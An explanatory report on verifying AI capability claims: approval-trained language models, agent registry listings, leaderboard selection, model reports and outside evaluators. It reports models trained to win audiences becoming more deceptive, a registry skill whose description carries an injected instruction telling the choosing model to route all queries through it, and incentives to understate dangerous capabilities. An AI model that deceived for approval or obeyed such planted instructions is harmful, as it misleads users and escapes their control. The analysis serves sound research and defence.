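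The guarantee needs several things that real users may not have:

1. The assistant behaves the same way after the choice as it did in the test. Collina and colleagues defend this on the grounds that training a model is expensive and its weights then stay fixed, but they expect it to become less realistic as agents keep more memory from one session to the next. A provider could also change the assistant's instructions once the customer has signed up.

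2. The user can measure the value she receives, averaged over the tasks she will actually have. In the model she also knows how likely each situation is and draws correct conclusions from everything she hears.

3. The providers' biases cancel, at least roughly, for this particular user. The model has only one user, or many with identical goals.

4. The providers have reached an equilibrium, which may be hard even to compute.

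Collina and colleagues tested the third requirement by giving GPT-4.1 mini 100 differently worded instructions and having each version rate 1,000 ethical scenarios. The "human" target ratings came from GPT-4.1 mini with the original instructions. The best weighted combination of versions had about half the average squared error of the best single version. For film ratings, where the target was the average rating by real viewers, the error fell by more than 70 percent. A plain average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single version. When they used real people's answers to opinion polls and the responses of nine language models, the best non-negative combination again beat the best single model.

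These results are encouraging, but they measure something weaker than ε, which is the largest error over all actions and facts rather than an average. A separate simulation of the selection game calculated ε, using small tables of three to nine actions and up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and usually better. In most cases, much of the benefit came from adding a second provider. The simulated providers were formulas that chose which action to recommend in each situation, so the test gives little evidence about how language models would compete.

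### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that competed for an audience that could judge only what it was told. According to the abstract, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

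In the sales test, a model received a real description of an electronic product from Amazon and wrote two pitches for it. GPT-4o mini then played 20 shoppers with different biographies. Each shopper read both pitches, wrote down its thoughts and picked a pitch. El and Zou used rejection fine-tuning to train the model to produce the pitch that most shoppers preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other. In a second method, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the shoppers' thoughts. They used 1,024 products for training and another 1,024 for testing.

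GPT-4o checked for deception by comparing each pitch with the original product description and judging whether the pitch misrepresented the product. In one case, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the description did not mention silicone. Human reviewers checked 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts on sales pitches and agreed with 18.

| Model and training method | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresent, before | After | Relative rise |
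|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 40% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |

The two headline figures come from different rows. The 6.3 percentage points are Llama's margin over an even split after rejection fine-tuning, and the 14.0 percent is its rise in misrepresentation after text feedback. That rise is only about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou had GPT-4o judge the pitches three times, and in two of those runs it flagged 2.54 percent of them both before and after training.

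The sales results also don't show that deception won over the shoppers, because misrepresentation rose most for Qwen, which gained almost no sales. The evidence is stronger when shoppers had demographic profiles, such as age and income, instead of biographies. With these profiles, Llama with text feedback won 57.1 percent of contests, and its share of misleading pitches rose from 2.4 to 3.6 percent, with no overlap between runs. Misrepresentation rose less in the other three combinations, by amounts that could easily be noise.

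The largest effect appeared in the social media test with the original audience. After text feedback, false information in Qwen's posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent as its win rate rose to 57.5 percent. False information in Llama's posts fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, although Llama also became more popular. So training for approval often increases deception, but not always.

Simulated shoppers might reward things that real ones wouldn't, such as a writing style like their own. El and Zou therefore showed pairs of product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), close to the simulated result. This shows that the pitches appeal to people too, but the participants never received a product, so they could not discover that a case wasn't silicone. El and Zou point out that real customers can draw on outside knowledge and punish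 made-up claims, which might reduce the deception.

### Approval and measured value

The shoppers in *Moloch's Bargain* chose between pitches, while the user in the selection game chooses between results. Competition is equally intense in both settings, but a made-up detail can win over only the shopper, who sees nothing but the pitch and has no later chance to penalize it. The user in the selection game has already measured what she gets. The rival pitches shown to shoppers also described the same product, so their writers had the shared knowledge that Milgrom and Roberts' argument requires, but neither writer could reply to the other.

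Most people choose an assistant based on its description or published test scores. They learn more as they use it, but only about work they can judge. A user who compares contract-review assistants in a free trial mostly learns which one's reviews sound most convincing. She would learn more by including a few agreements whose defects she already knows.

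## Skills advertised in agent registries

An AI agent that needs help partway through a task may have to choose another agent from its published description alone, whereas a person can try several assistants before choosing one. Two standards shape these descriptions. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google created and the Linux Foundation now governs, lets agents delegate work to one another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets a language model use tools that a server offers, such as a database search.

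### What a listing contains

An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a short file at a fixed address on its provider's website. The card gives the agent's name, the address to call, the login it requires and a list of skills. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference defines a skill as something the agent is "highly likely to succeed at". It includes fields for each skill's name, description, tags, sample requests and accepted formats, but none for how often the agent succeeds. Every listed skill is therefore a claim of high reliability, with no evidence that another agent could check.

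Tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have the same gap. As of the July 28, 2026 release, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines a tool by its name, description, inputs, outputs and optional annotations about its behavior, such as whether it only reads data or might delete data. Clients, the programs that call the tools, must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. In a blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that a server could label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files.

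If a tool has no annotations, clients should assume it might destroy data. Milgrom's skeptical buyer similarly assumes the worst when a seller withholds information, but Milgrom's sellers can't fake their evidence. A server can falsely annotate a dangerous tool as safe to avoid suspicion, so distrusting unannotated tools may produce more annotations without making them more accurate.

Registries, the directories that collect these listings, don't verify the advertised skills. The official MCP Registry treats quality as out of scope and leaves it to client programs, other directories and outside reviews. The community-run A2A Registry gives "We trust the agent card" as its key principle.

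Few companies have published an agent card. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, describes a search of 20,185 working web hosts linked to software interfaces, which found cards from 65 providers. Forty-one of the 65 failed a basic check of the file's format, and 15 were at an old address where current clients don't look. Some of the 41 may be valid, because Lane counts the "supportedInterfaces" field as an error, while Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, lists it as the correct field in the current version.

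Lane also calls the card one of the few signals of readiness for agents that can't be faked, because only the provider can put it on its own website. That is true of the card's existence, but a provider can still list false skills on it.

### What a signature proves

A2A cards can carry a digital signature. According to Ghumare, version 0.3 added the signature field, and version 1.0 specified how to produce and check the signature. The provider converts the card to a standard form and signs it with a private key, and a client checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a skill or an address since the card was signed.

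Signing agent cards helps against an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address where clients send work. But the attacker can sign the altered card with their own key, so, as Ghumare points out, the client still has to decide whether to trust the organization behind the key. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification", but they verify identity only if the client can identify the key's owner.

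Even then, the client has learned only who made the claim. The provider of an incompetent agent can sign a card too, so a signature doesn't show that the claim is true. If the claim turns out to be false, the signature lets the client attribute it to the right company.

MCP tool descriptions have no signature field, but the MCP Registry ties each server's name to a verified GitHub account or web domain. This establishes only who published the listing. A newer draft standard, Agentic Resource Discovery, adds a "trust manifest", which Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* describes as a cryptographic layer for proving that an agent is authentic and for meeting compliance standards. A client cannot learn from the verified name or the manifest how often the agent is right.

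### A well-written summary that is wrong

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes a planning agent reviewing a contract. The planner needs a summary of the indemnification clauses, which set out who covers whose losses, and finds a registered agent that advertises exactly this skill. That agent, which runs on a smaller, cheaper model, returns a fluent summary that mixes up which party indemnifies which, and the planner copies the mistake into its final document. The planner has no warning of the error because the agent answered promptly and in the right format.

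Mittal calls this kind of failure "confident-wrong". Taking the majority answer from several agents gives only limited protection, because agents with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

Errors also build up when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose one agent extracts a contract's obligations, a second summarizes the clauses, a third resolves the cross-references, and each is right 85 percent of the time. The final result is right only if all three are:

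0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61.

The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Without that assumption, Mittal adds the three error rates to get at most a 45 percent chance of failure, or at least a 55 percent chance of success. At the other extreme, if all three agents failed on exactly the same contracts, the chain would be right 85 percent of the time.

If checks between the steps each caught half of the errors, the chain's success rate would rise to 79 percent by Mittal's formula. But that figure holds only if every caught error is also corrected. If a failed check only stopped the job, the planner would still get a correct result 61 percent of the time, a warning 21 percent of the time, and a wrong result with no warning 18 percent of the time.

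### When honest listings can last

Mittal explains such failures using Akerlof's market for lemons. Reliable and unreliable agents publish the same listing, so providers earn nothing extra by spending money on reliability, and in Mittal's model they all stop doing so.

Honest listings require a test that is harder for unreliable agents to pass. Let g be what an unreliable provider gains when callers take its agent for a reliable one. Passing the test costs a reliable provider h, and an unreliable provider h + c. Mittal proves that the test can separate the two kinds of provider if and only if

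h ≤ g < h + c.

Sustaining a false claim must cost more than it gains, while proving a true one must not. In Mittal's simulation, reliable agents are right 92 percent of the time and unreliable ones 55 percent, so g is 0.37. If passing costs a reliable provider 0.10, it must cost an unreliable one more than 0.37, a difference of more than 0.27.

The cost of a false claim can include future business. If p is the chance of getting caught in each period and δ is how much the provider values the next period relative to this one, Mittal puts the expected loss at roughly

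p × g × δ/(1 − δ).

This loss exceeds g only if δ is above 0.91 when the chance of detection is 10 percent, or above 0.99 when the chance is 1 percent. A provider that can drop its name and return under a new one has little future business to lose. Mittal concedes that the problem may have no solution within the protocols if identities are disposable or nobody can build a credible test.

The paper is analytical and reports no measurements of real agents. Its simulation uses assumed success rates and queries no language model, so it can only illustrate the proofs. With unverified listings, nearly all the simulated agents end up unreliable, and a chain of five is right about 5 percent of the time. With Mittal's remedies, the chain is right more than 80 percent of the time, but that case also includes a check at each step that catches half the errors. The formula can separate the two effects.

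| Agents in a five-step chain | Without checks | With checks that catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each right 55% of the time | 5% | 28% |
| Each right 92% of the time | 66% | 82% |

Most of the improvement comes from having better agents, which in the model depends on callers being able to recognize them.

A bigger difficulty is that providers in the model know how reliable they are, whereas Mittal describes confident-wrong agents as sincerely mistaken about themselves. The cost of the test won't deter a provider that wrongly believes its agent is reliable, so the test must also be accurate enough to fail that agent.

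### Success rates, test tasks and memory

Mittal's first remedy is a more informative listing. An agent that now lists only "summarizes indemnification clauses" would add that its accuracy is about 91 percent on a named test, and give the test's size and date. It would also state that accuracy falls on documents longer than about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and that the figure applies to one version of the underlying model and expires after thirty days. The reference to the evidence matters most, because without it the accuracy figure would be as easy to invent as the skill.

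Mittal would put this information in extra fields on A2A cards and in the annotations of MCP tools. MCP annotations may be a poor place for it. According to the Model Context Protocol blog post, annotations work best when they remain useful even if some servers get them wrong, and anything whose value depends on being true belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it. A false success rate is of little use, so a client would have to check the evidence before using the rate.

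A caller can also test an agent by sending it a task with a known answer. Mittal estimates that this adds at most one call for each new pairing of provider and task. A single test proves very little, because an agent that is right only 55 percent of the time still has a 55 percent chance of passing. With ten test tasks and a pass mark of eight, 96 percent of the reliable agents in Mittal's simulation would pass, as would 10 percent of the unreliable ones. A provider that could recognize the test tasks might also use a better model for them than for ordinary work.

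The third remedy is a shared record of past results. If the provider changes the underlying model, earlier results expire and the agent must be tested again. This rule is meant to catch agents that suddenly get worse while their listings stay the same. But the provider fills in the version number, and one that has quietly switched to a cheaper model has a strong incentive not to update it. Callers would then have to wait for the listing to expire or for bad results to accumulate.

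### What published skills do

Some claims can be checked without giving the agent a task. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) audited 49,943 skills from OpenClaw, a public registry. A skill here is a package of code, settings and written instructions that a user installs to extend an agent. The audit compared what each skill's description declared with what its code and instructions could do, using a list of 29 capabilities such as reading files, using passwords and sending data over a network.

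Wu and colleagues found at least one mismatch between declared and actual capabilities in 80 percent of the skills, or 91 percent by a broader count. Slightly more than half of the 250,706 mismatches were capabilities the skill had but didn't declare. The rest were capabilities it declared but didn't have. These look more like inflation, but the researchers think the pattern fits developers who copied a template and left in permissions their skill never uses.

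An estimated 81.1 percent of the classified mismatches came from oversight and 18.9 percent from hostile intent. These figures are estimates because a language model helped make the judgments, and they are shares of mismatches, not of all skills. A penalty for deliberate lies would miss most mismatches. An automatic check for mismatches before a skill enters the registry could catch both kinds.

One hostile skill was disguised as a messaging add-on. Its description file contained an instruction to use the skill, which sent every interaction through a hidden program, for all of the user's questions. The model choosing between skills reads the description and may obey it, so the skill didn't have to claim to be better than its rivals. Ghumare mentions a similar attack on A2A, in which a card's descriptions and sample requests contain hidden instructions for the client's model.

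The audit covers what skills can access, not how well they work, so a skill that declares every file it opens may still handle indemnification clauses incorrectly.

### Reputation in a simulated job market

Judging how well agents work requires looking at their results. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a simulated job market in which agents have hidden skills and public reputations. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. The platform selects bids by price and reputation, then updates the winner's reputation based on the quality of its work.

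This market's standard scoring rule gives reputation 60 percent of the weight, so an agent with a reputation of 0.5 has to bid about 45 percent as much as an agent with 0.85 to get the same score. But a low price can make up for a mediocre record, as these averages over ten runs show.

| Agent | Reputation (out of 5) | Winning bid as share of budget | Share of market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.34 | 55% | 15.0% |
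| GPT-5 | 2.80 | 74% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.36 | 73% | 10.9% |
| Fixed rule: bid on the best-paid jobs | 3.33 | 80% | 5.2% |

GPT-5 won the second-largest share of the market with one of the lowest reputations.

The reputation formula gives recent jobs more weight. In one test, each new result reduced the weight of all earlier ones by 15 percent. With that setting and a starting reputation of 0.5, an agent that always delivers a quality of 0.9 settles at a reputation of about 0.85. If its provider then switches to a model that delivers 0.5, the agent still has a reputation of about 0.65 after five more jobs. Mittal's reset would remove the overstatement immediately, but only if someone reported the switch.

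The platform's payment method also affected how skilled agents became. A flat fee for each job gave them less reason to train. When pay depended on the quality of the work, they trained more and clients got better results. Publishing the winning prices had the opposite effect because agents undercut one another and trained less.

An AI agent can take on many jobs at once, so a small lead in reputation can bring in a great deal of work. In a simulation with only one type of job, the market was highly unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.70 (0 means equal shares, and 1 means that one agent gets everything). With 64 types of job and a separate reputation for each, the coefficient fell to 0.24. A false reputation is probably more profitable in a more concentrated market, though the simulation doesn't test that.

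Chiu and colleagues' agents could not advertise skills they lacked, and the platform scored every job. The results therefore show what reputation can do when someone reliably measures quality, but the planner in Mittal's example had no such measurement.

### Who checks the attester

Instead of each testing an agent themselves, callers could rely on an attester, an independent party that tests the agent and signs the result. They would then have to trust the attester, which may be careless or paid by the provider. Mittal acknowledges this risk and notes that some of the companies that vouch for the identity of websites have themselves been compromised.

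Mittal's main reply is that an attester should publish the test it ran, the settings needed to repeat it and a signed transcript in a public log that can be added to but not altered, rather than ask to be trusted. Anyone who reruns the test can then expose a made-up result. Website certificates already have a public log of this kind, called Certificate Transparency. An attestation in this form comes close to meeting Grossman's requirement that a third party be able to check the claim.

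Attestation works less well when others can't repeat the test. Lawyers can rarely publish their clients' contracts, for example, so if an attester used real ones, others would have to trust its results. Mittal also concedes that no one can tell from a log whether an attester chose tests that happened to suit the provider.

The second reply is that callers who distrust every attester can run their own tests, so a corrupt attester creates extra work but doesn't prevent safe delegation. This holds only for callers who already know the attester is corrupt, since the others will rely on its results until they find out.

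Mittal therefore also proposes that attesters post a bond, which they would forfeit to a harmed caller if a rerun showed that they had inflated a result. Callers could consult several attesters and compare each one's figures with their own results. An attester might report 92 percent accuracy for an agent that is right 82 percent of the time. A caller that accepted a 5 percent risk of a false alarm would need to check about 60 tasks to have a four-in-five chance of noticing. Callers that pooled their results would notice sooner, but they would still have to recognize wrong summaries.

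## Developers' benchmark scores and outside testers

AI developers already publish something close to an attested result when they release a model and announce its benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and a rule for scoring them. Inventing a score is risky because anyone with access to the tasks and the model can repeat the test. Benchmark scores therefore look like verifiable claims, and by the unraveling argument developers should publish even mediocre ones.

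In that argument, each developer has one score to publish or withhold. A real developer can choose among many benchmarks, several versions of its model and repeated runs of the same test. Every number it publishes can be accurate even if the selection makes the model look better than it is. Customers could allow for this if they knew how many results the developer had to choose from, but they can't tell that from a published score.

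### The best of 27 results

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each result is the true score plus a random error whose typical size is one standard error. A single result has about a 97.4 percent chance of being less than 1.95 standard errors above the true score, so the chance that all 27 are is 0.974^27, or about one half. The best result therefore has about an even chance of overstating the true score by at least 1.95 standard errors, and the average overstatement is 2.0 standard errors.

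Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 percent of their contests. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had 27 unreleased variants in these contests in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

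A score's standard error shrinks as the number of votes grows. A vote between two equally good models is a coin toss, so the share of wins after n votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near an even match, each point of score changes the expected share of wins by 0.00144. Dividing 0.5/√n by 0.00144 gives a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

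| Equally good variants tested | Overstatement in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

A model with a 22-point lead wins only 53 percent of contests, an advantage few users would notice, but that lead can move it several places up a crowded ranking. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

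Testing many variants harms customers when developers test different numbers of them and customers can't see the difference. A developer that tested one variant can publish the same score as one that tested 27, although the second probably has the weaker model. If every developer tested 27, all the scores would rise by about the same amount and customers could ignore the increase. The hidden differences resemble the costly-lie model when users don't know how much each provider inflates.

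### Private testing before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues identified the private variants by sampling contests on the site from January to March 2025. Besides Meta's 27, they found 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the site's separate ranking for image tasks. They could not see the variants' scores, so the count doesn't show how much Meta gained from choosing among them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and their interest began when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests.

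Llama 4 also raised a simpler problem, because the model with the impressive score was not the one Meta released. Meta's launch announcement advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (Willison, 2025). The site's operators later complained, in a statement Willison reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The standard version, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder (2025). The Decoder also reported that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit".

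In their first reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the operators said they publish a score only for the model a developer releases, so nobody can simply report the highest score from testing. Willison objected that a developer can still test dozens of variants and release whichever scored highest.

A longer reply from Arena disputed how much a developer could gain this way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a simulation in which private testing adds about 50 points with 20 variants, according to the main text, or about 100 points with 10 variants, according to a summary box. In Arena's own simulation, the gain was around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Arena also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can choose between two equally good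 copies will still publish whichever score is higher by chance.

Much of the disagreement is about variants that differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out the site's case, argues that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality, and that finding the best variant is part of a benchmark's job. In practice, both luck and quality matter. If variants' true scores typically vary by 11 points, as much as the error after 1,000 votes, the best of 27 results will be about 31 points above the average variant. Half of that gap is luck and half is real quality, which benefits customers as long as the developer releases that variant and they want what Arena's voters want. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, the versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

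The effect of luck also shrinks as new votes arrive. A variant that starts 22 points too high after 1,000 votes would be about 7 points too high after 2,000 more, if the score counts all 3,000 votes equally. A score that counts only the new votes has no such bias. But the bias is largest at launch, when customers and journalists follow a model most closely.

Private testing also gives developers visitors' requests along with the votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. They then trained a small model on varying amounts of this data and tested it on ArenaHard, which is built from the site's requests. The model won 23.5 percent of comparisons when trained on none of the data and 49.9 percent when the data made up 70 percent of the training mix. Results on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard is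 a fixed set of 500 requests judged by a language model rather than people. Even so, the experiment shows how a model's score can rise much more than its usefulness elsewhere without the developer making any false statement.

### What the leaderboard changed

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish the score of every variant tested, with no option to withdraw, and to cap the number tested at once, perhaps at three. A cap of three would limit the gain from luck to 9 points after 1,000 votes, according to the table. In its reply, Arena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

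The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, apply a similar label more widely. Any model that was tested anonymously has a "preliminary" score until it collects enough new votes after its release, though the rules don't set a number. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, as they did with Meta's Llama 4, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

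Developers may still test several variants in private and withdraw any of them, and Arena sends the results only to the developer. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with just over 400 public models. As late as April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also let a developer choose the standing instructions its public model would follow during testing. The current rules no longer contain this provision. Arena knows how many variants each developer tried, and publishing that number beside each score would let readers take it into account, even if the unsuccessful variants' scores stayed private.

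### Looking for selection across benchmarks

A developer can also be involved in a benchmark before its models are tested on it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. OpenAI paid for it, then cited its results when announcing the o3 model in December 2024. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that the two organizations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until then, and that only a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from training on the problems. This isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on them, but readers of the score didn't know to ask whether it had.

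Such cases don't show how common the problem is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for it statistically and found no significant sign that developers tune models for the benchmarks they report or report scores selectively. Their method places models and benchmarks on one scale. A model with capability C, taking a benchmark with difficulty D, should score

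1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks range in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting this formula to 1,324 scores gives an estimate of each model's capability, even for models that never took the same tests.

To look for gaming, Ho and colleagues split recent benchmarks into nine that at least one of eight leading developers had reported and ten that none had. They then estimated every model's capability separately from each group. If developers trained for the benchmarks they report, or reported only those that suited them, models should look more capable on the first group. They did, but only by 0.12 units, less than three months of progress at the usual pace of the leading models. When the researchers repeatedly divided the benchmarks at random, chance alone produced a gap that large between 10 and 37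 percent of the time, depending on which benchmark they used to align the two scales. That is above the 5 percent threshold usually used for statistical significance.

This is useful evidence against large-scale gaming, but it can't rule out smaller-scale gaming. The comparison covered only nineteen benchmarks, and the gap was in the direction that gaming would produce. The method would also miss inflation that affected every model equally, because the benchmark would just look easier. And some of the scores came from Epoch AI's own runs, where developers couldn't pick their best attempt. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the five researchers. The other three work at Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath.

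The same analysis shows that developers can benefit, without cheating, from choosing benchmarks that favor their own models. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

### What model reports leave out

Developers also publish longer model reports, which describe how they tested a new model for dangerous abilities. McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for the sections on chemical and biological weapons, with 28 criteria for the information an outsider needs to judge a test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard.

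OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its best-described test. The figures were 11 of 23 for Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven criteria went entirely unmet in all three reports. None of the reports included a sample question, fully described the methods used to get the model's best performance, or specified what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

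Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of them. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59 percent, on a test of solving problems in virology experiments that asked for one correct answer from a list. On a harder version, which requires finding every correct answer, the test's creators later measured 44 percent for o3 and 35 percent for o1, an improvement that the easier version did not show. OpenAI did state which version it used, and the creators had not yet published their recommendation to use the harder one.

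If readers assumed the worst about every missing detail, a developer with nothing to hide would provide it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the most open companies at the time, but all three left out details that others had shown were easy to provide. For their virology results, Google gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship models. The penalty for withholding information therefore appears to have been weak in 2025, although Reed and colleagues didn't measure how customers or regulators reacted.

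Developers also have good reasons to withhold some of this information. Publishing test questions about weapons can be dangerous, and a future model may train on any question that becomes public. The standard gives credit when a developer withholds a detail for security reasons and an outside party vouches for it.

### Who controls an outside test

When an outsider runs a benchmark, the developer cannot choose which runs to report. Artificial Analysis runs tests such as AA-Omniscience on released models. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model or check the developer's internal records, and the developer can attach conditions.

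In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own set of software tasks, with access to the final model and its unedited reasoning. However, METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report, so readers can't tell what it would have contained without that approval.

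Both companies later announced looser terms for evaluators who work inside the company. Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's and said that METR would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, though it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI set out its terms for four organizations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

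| Arrangement | What the evaluators can examine | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | One model, including its reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Internal systems, with access similar to an employee's | METR publishes, and Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Four organizations at OpenAI, November 2026 | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | The evaluators publish, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

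A right to redact is weaker than a veto, because the company can't suppress the overall conclusion. How much redaction weakens a report depends on whether readers can tell that something important is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Readers who trust METR therefore don't need to assume that each redaction hides something important.

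That trust depends partly on evaluators' financial and personal ties. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant in that position would probably have to decline the audit, and that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. The second objection is harder to meet, because even an evaluator with no personal ties could lose its access after an unwelcome report and may want to avoid that.

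### When a low score looks better

Most of this outside testing assesses how dangerous models are. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to check claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". A customer can learn something about how well a model programs from METR's software tasks, but almost nothing from a review of catastrophic risks about whether an assistant will catch a bad clause in a tenancy agreement.

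In risk assessments, a developer can also gain from making its model look less capable. A high score for reviewing contracts attracts customers, but a high score for helping with weapons may bring expensive safeguards, a delayed release or legal restrictions. If the developer reports the lowest of 27 equally valid results, that score is about two standard errors below the true value. Weak attempts to draw out a model's abilities also lower its scores, so the missing descriptions of those methods in model reports matter more than they may seem to. The same company wants to impress its customers and reassure its regulators, which breaks the assumption that a sender always wants to push beliefs in the same direction.

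Anthropic's account of its own research speed may be an example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an August 2026 report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two overall also seemed plausible. The public sentence summarized the central estimate fairly but left out how close it was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

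## Penalties for false claims and guarantees of results

A tenant who can't check an assistant's contract reviews in advance may still have reason to believe a claim about them if the provider would lose money for making a false one. A regulator or court can impose that loss afterwards, or the provider can promise to pay if its assistant fails. The costly-lie model treats the size of the penalty as given, but in practice it depends on whether anyone investigates, what they have to prove, and whether the provider can still pay.

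### A test score for the wrong kind of text

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. In 2025 it acted against Workado, a company with a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI program wrote a text. Workado's website advertised the tool as 98 percent accurate until June 2024.

According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado took its accuracy figure of 98.3 percent from tests that students in Norway ran on academic text. The students had built the tool's underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, but never tested it on such writing. In the students' published results for non-academic text, the model's best accuracy on a mixture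 of human and AI writing was 74.5 percent, and it recognized only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts.

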